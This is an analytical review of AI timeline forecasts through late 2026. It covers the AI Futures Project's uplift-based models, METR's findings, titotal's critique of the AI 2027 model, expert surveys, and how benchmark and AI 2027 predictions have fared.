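By August 2026 the group had lost some confidence in the time-horizon method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other methods and gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

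The simple version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's best guesses were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. The amount by which uplift exceeds 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. Each row below replaces one of the three numbers with another value from the August update.

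| Change | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, from an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's trials | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, from the full model | September 2028 |

Present uplift causes the widest spread, even though it sounds easy to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as close to a lower bound because METR believes its trial missed the tasks where AI helped most.

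The evidence for the doubling time is also weak. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another seven months later. The first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The second is a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the increase may come from the change of method. Kokotajlo chose a slower rate than the surveys imply, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

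The other new method relates revenue to capability. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the group guesses what a company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. Their agreement would be more impressive if different people had chosen the inputs. The AI Futures Project concedes that its members may have leaned unconsciously toward their existing views, though they tried to set the inputs before looking at the results. Eli Lifland, however, saw results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

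The forecasters then adjust the model's output by judgment. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowered to 60% because he found it overconfident. These were their final forecasts in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
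| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters use the same model and mostly the same data, but their medians are up to 26 months apart. Lifland's range covers more than four decades.

### The shift to 2027

On November 10, 2026, the group announced a much earlier forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They reach this milestone when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. It comes later than the Automated Coder, so the forecast moved by more than a comparison with the August table suggests. Lifland's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

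The forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, and it doesn't cover AI that can do every job. For AI that could automate all white-collar work, the group's members put the chance before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

METR's study of Anthropic was the main reason for the change. The group calculated that, if METR is right, AI progress was already 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

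The group then tried several ways of extending the new data:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only model runs that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
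| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from the weakest procedure. If a model gives less than a 4% chance to what happened, the most likely explanation may be that the model is wrong, and the few runs that match will share its faults. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion. When the group also required runs to match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later.

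The other methods don't depend on those rare runs, but several still rely on what Anthropic reports about itself. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, AI alone would account for a speed-up of about 1.24 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, so the low end of METR's range would be within what he expected.

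In the same weeks, many other people who worry about AI risk moved their forecasts to earlier dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small community in which most still think the worst outcomes are years away, not months. Its members were largely reacting to the same heavily redacted report, so their forecasts aren't independent.

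### A physicist's critique

The fullest published criticism of the group's method came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes as titotal, and it concerns the original 2025 model. He argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with neither a strong theoretical justification nor a record of matching data. He showed that many curves fit METR's results but imply different futures. He also found that the model reproduced the past poorly when run backwards, and he objected to the heavy weight it gave to faster-than-exponential growth.

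The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts some of titotal's criticisms and rejects the rest. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that had made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months too early. After the group dealt with all the problems that titotal and another critic had found, and a few it had found itself, the median in one version moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to 30%.

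The group regards corrections of this size as normal in a young field. It argues that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, since anyone deciding whether to start law school already relies on some view of AI's future. This is a good argument for building models but a weaker one for trusting a particular median, because a reader in April 2025 had no way to know that the figure contained more than two years of correctable error.

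The group said it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight than its original 45%. An AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to grow faster than exponentially before such an AI appeared. The group also expects a model to go from a horizon of 1,000 years to one of 2,000 faster than from one minute to two, because very long tasks have more skills in common than short ones do.

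The first argument is valid for METR's definition, which measures tasks by the time people need. But it assumes that AI will surpass people at tasks of every length, and it doesn't show when the curve would bend. The curve could stay exponential for another ten doublings without contradicting the argument. Whether long tasks share so many skills is an empirical question, and METR has too few reliable measurements of long tasks to answer it.

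### Forecasters who rely less on curves

Surveys of AI researchers produce much later dates. In 2023, the median date was 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task and 2116 for fully automating labor. Both milestones are harder than the group's Superhuman AI Researcher, which only has to be good at AI research. A respondent could expect that system in 2027 and still, without contradiction, give 2047 for AI outperforming people at every task if she thought AI would be slow to master physical work.

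Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still disagree widely. They also find that changing how a question is framed can move answers by 10 to 15 years, even when the milestone stays the same. The AI Futures Project gives surveys little weight because it thinks most experts haven't considered the question in depth.

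Survey medians have also shifted. Between two surveys a year apart, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Revisions this large suggest that the earlier answers were not well grounded, but they don't show that the new ones are right.

Some forecasters accept the recent data but dispute what follows from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence only about the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think the hard part comes afterwards, when AI has to learn fields where good data are scarce. His objection applies mainly to the forecast of AI that can do all white-collar work and hardly affects the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

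thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a deliberate slowdown. He thinks many people are now overcorrecting for having ignored earlier signs.

### The record on test scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores have the advantage that anyone can check them within a year or two. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on MMLU. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, but the best model reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best score was 67.5%. The forecasters were too optimistic on a third test, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

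The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 whose participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The experts' median date for an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Superforecasters tend to start from how rarely dramatic changes happen, which works well for elections and wars but worked badly here.

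Cotra based a more recent forecast on the curve. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case growth had sped up. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Each of METR's 19 longest software tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

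METR's 2026 task suite can't show which of Cotra's two forecasts was more accurate, because both are above the range it measures reliably. If Todd's extrapolated estimate of 30 to 40 hours is right, her January forecast was a little low and her February forecast was much too high. Cotra had warned that her colleagues might struggle to build tasks hard enough to remain useful through the year.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. In early 2025, Greenblatt thought unusually fast progress that year was quite plausible. It didn't come, and in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) he lowered his probability that AI research would be fully automated before 2028. He thought AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of that year. A few months later, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast.

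The least accurate forecasts were too low, and they came from people who gave little weight to recent trends. This is a reason to take trends seriously when predicting next year's scores. It is a weaker reason to adjust every forecast upward, because forecasters who know they used to guess too low may already be compensating.

### How AI 2027 is doing

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for people to grade it. Its title names the year its writers considered most likely, but their medians were somewhat later. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

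*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, concluded that essentially every prediction the scenario made for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, about a month late. The scenario was only five months old in August, so events took six months to cover five months of predictions, which is 83% of the predicted speed.

The project's own grades are similar. It put progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in April 2026 and at 70% to 90% in August, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The two grades aren't strictly comparable, because in August the project dropped some older predictions and changed how it estimated AI's effect on research. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

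The pace varied widely across predictions. The AI Futures Project thinks the early 2026 chapter, about coding automation, was very accurate. The next chapter predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen. Chinese models trailed by about seven months, close to the predicted six. AI's effect on research speed lagged far behind the other measures, partly because the group now thinks its initial estimate of that effect was too high. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, as measured by one survey.

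In November the group reported that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam calculated that the scenario overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of real research tasks AI could complete. In the scenario, agents handle tasks of several months by late 2026. If task length doubles every four months, a 100-fold increase takes more than two years.

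Both claims can be true if agents speed up research mainly by doing large numbers of short tasks. In that case, the scenario got the acceleration roughly right, but partly for the wrong reason, and a forecaster who adjusts its dates by a single "pace" will miss this. Reality is ahead of the scenario on some measures and far behind it on others.

### The record on transformation

Very few forecasts of AGI or transformative AI have come due, and those that have did badly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of computing power with his estimate of the brain's computing power and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s, and it is too early to score their forecasts.

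*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* nevertheless credits this approach with a surprisingly good record, because those early dates now look more accurate than what most people believed at the time. That judgment assumes AGI is close, so it can't be evidence that AGI is close.

The same work describes how later models changed with their inputs. Tom Davidson's economic model first gave 2040, then the late 2020s or early 2030s after an update with newer data on computing power and algorithms. The AI Futures Project's own dates moved three to five years later between April and December 2025, mostly because it changed how it modeled AI's help with research, then moved earlier again in 2026. The medians for an Automated Coder were as follows.

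| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Forecasters should revise their estimates when new evidence arrives, but a median that moves by several years within 12 months is a poor basis for plans that depend on the exact date. Sarma and colleagues similarly list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses and advise governments to prepare for a range of dates.

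Tests that AI has already saturated come closest to showing how such forecasts turn out. In 2015, image classifiers beat the error rate that researchers had estimated for a person on ImageNet. The next year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method behind them, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, and hospitals need tools that work on every scanner and patient. ImageNet had its largest effect by convincing researchers that large neural networks work. Researchers then applied these networks to speech, translation and eventually chatbots.

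Reading comprehension followed a similar course. In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft narrowly beat the human score on SQuAD, a test whose answers are always phrases from a given paragraph. Alibaba expected the technology to spread to customer service and to answering patients' medical questions. But researchers had already shown that adding one distracting sentence to the paragraph could halve such systems' accuracy. Chatbots that could answer questions on almost anything arrived about five years later and used much larger models trained in a different way.

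In both cases AI eventually had wide effects, but later or in different places than expected. These examples show that a forecast can be right about the direction of the technology but wrong about which jobs it will change and when. However, two famous examples don't provide a base rate, and today's agents can do far more than a program that labels photographs.

### Will the trends continue?

The first reason to expect a slowdown is that the inputs can't grow at their present rate forever. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* lists chip production, energy, investment and the supply of researchers as possible limits. Lifland adds training data to the list, since useful data may run short if models can't generate enough of their own. Halstead suggests that reliability could become the limit. If agents gain technical skill faster than good judgment or honesty, engineers will have to keep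 checking their work, and the speed-up will level off.

Past growth is a poor guide to how near such a limit is. On a logistic curve, which levels off at a ceiling, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached, so growth barely slows at first.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Current doubling time |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months |
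| 50% | 8.0 months |

On a logistic curve that has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time has lengthened by less than two weeks, far too little to detect with METR's margins of error. The steady trend so far is therefore compatible with a time horizon that never grows more than tenfold from here. It is equally compatible with a much higher ceiling, so the logistic curve adds uncertainty to forecasts without implying a slowdown.

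The main reason to expect faster growth is AI's contribution to its own development. METR's study suggests that this effect is already large at Anthropic, though researchers disagree about how much of it comes from extra computing power. The effect can also hide a slowdown elsewhere. If computing power grows more slowly while AI makes researchers more productive, the curve could stay straight for a while, and forecasters who look only at the curve would miss both changes.

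In December 2025, frontier AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their combined revenue was growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. The AI Futures Project calculated that, at that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation leaves out any limits to growth, and the project points out that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. The group still gives the result some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

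People can also slow the trend on purpose. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their November forecast with a call for an industry-wide pause, and since August they have predicted only what would happen if development went as fast as technically possible. If companies or governments do slow development and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the missed date alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong.
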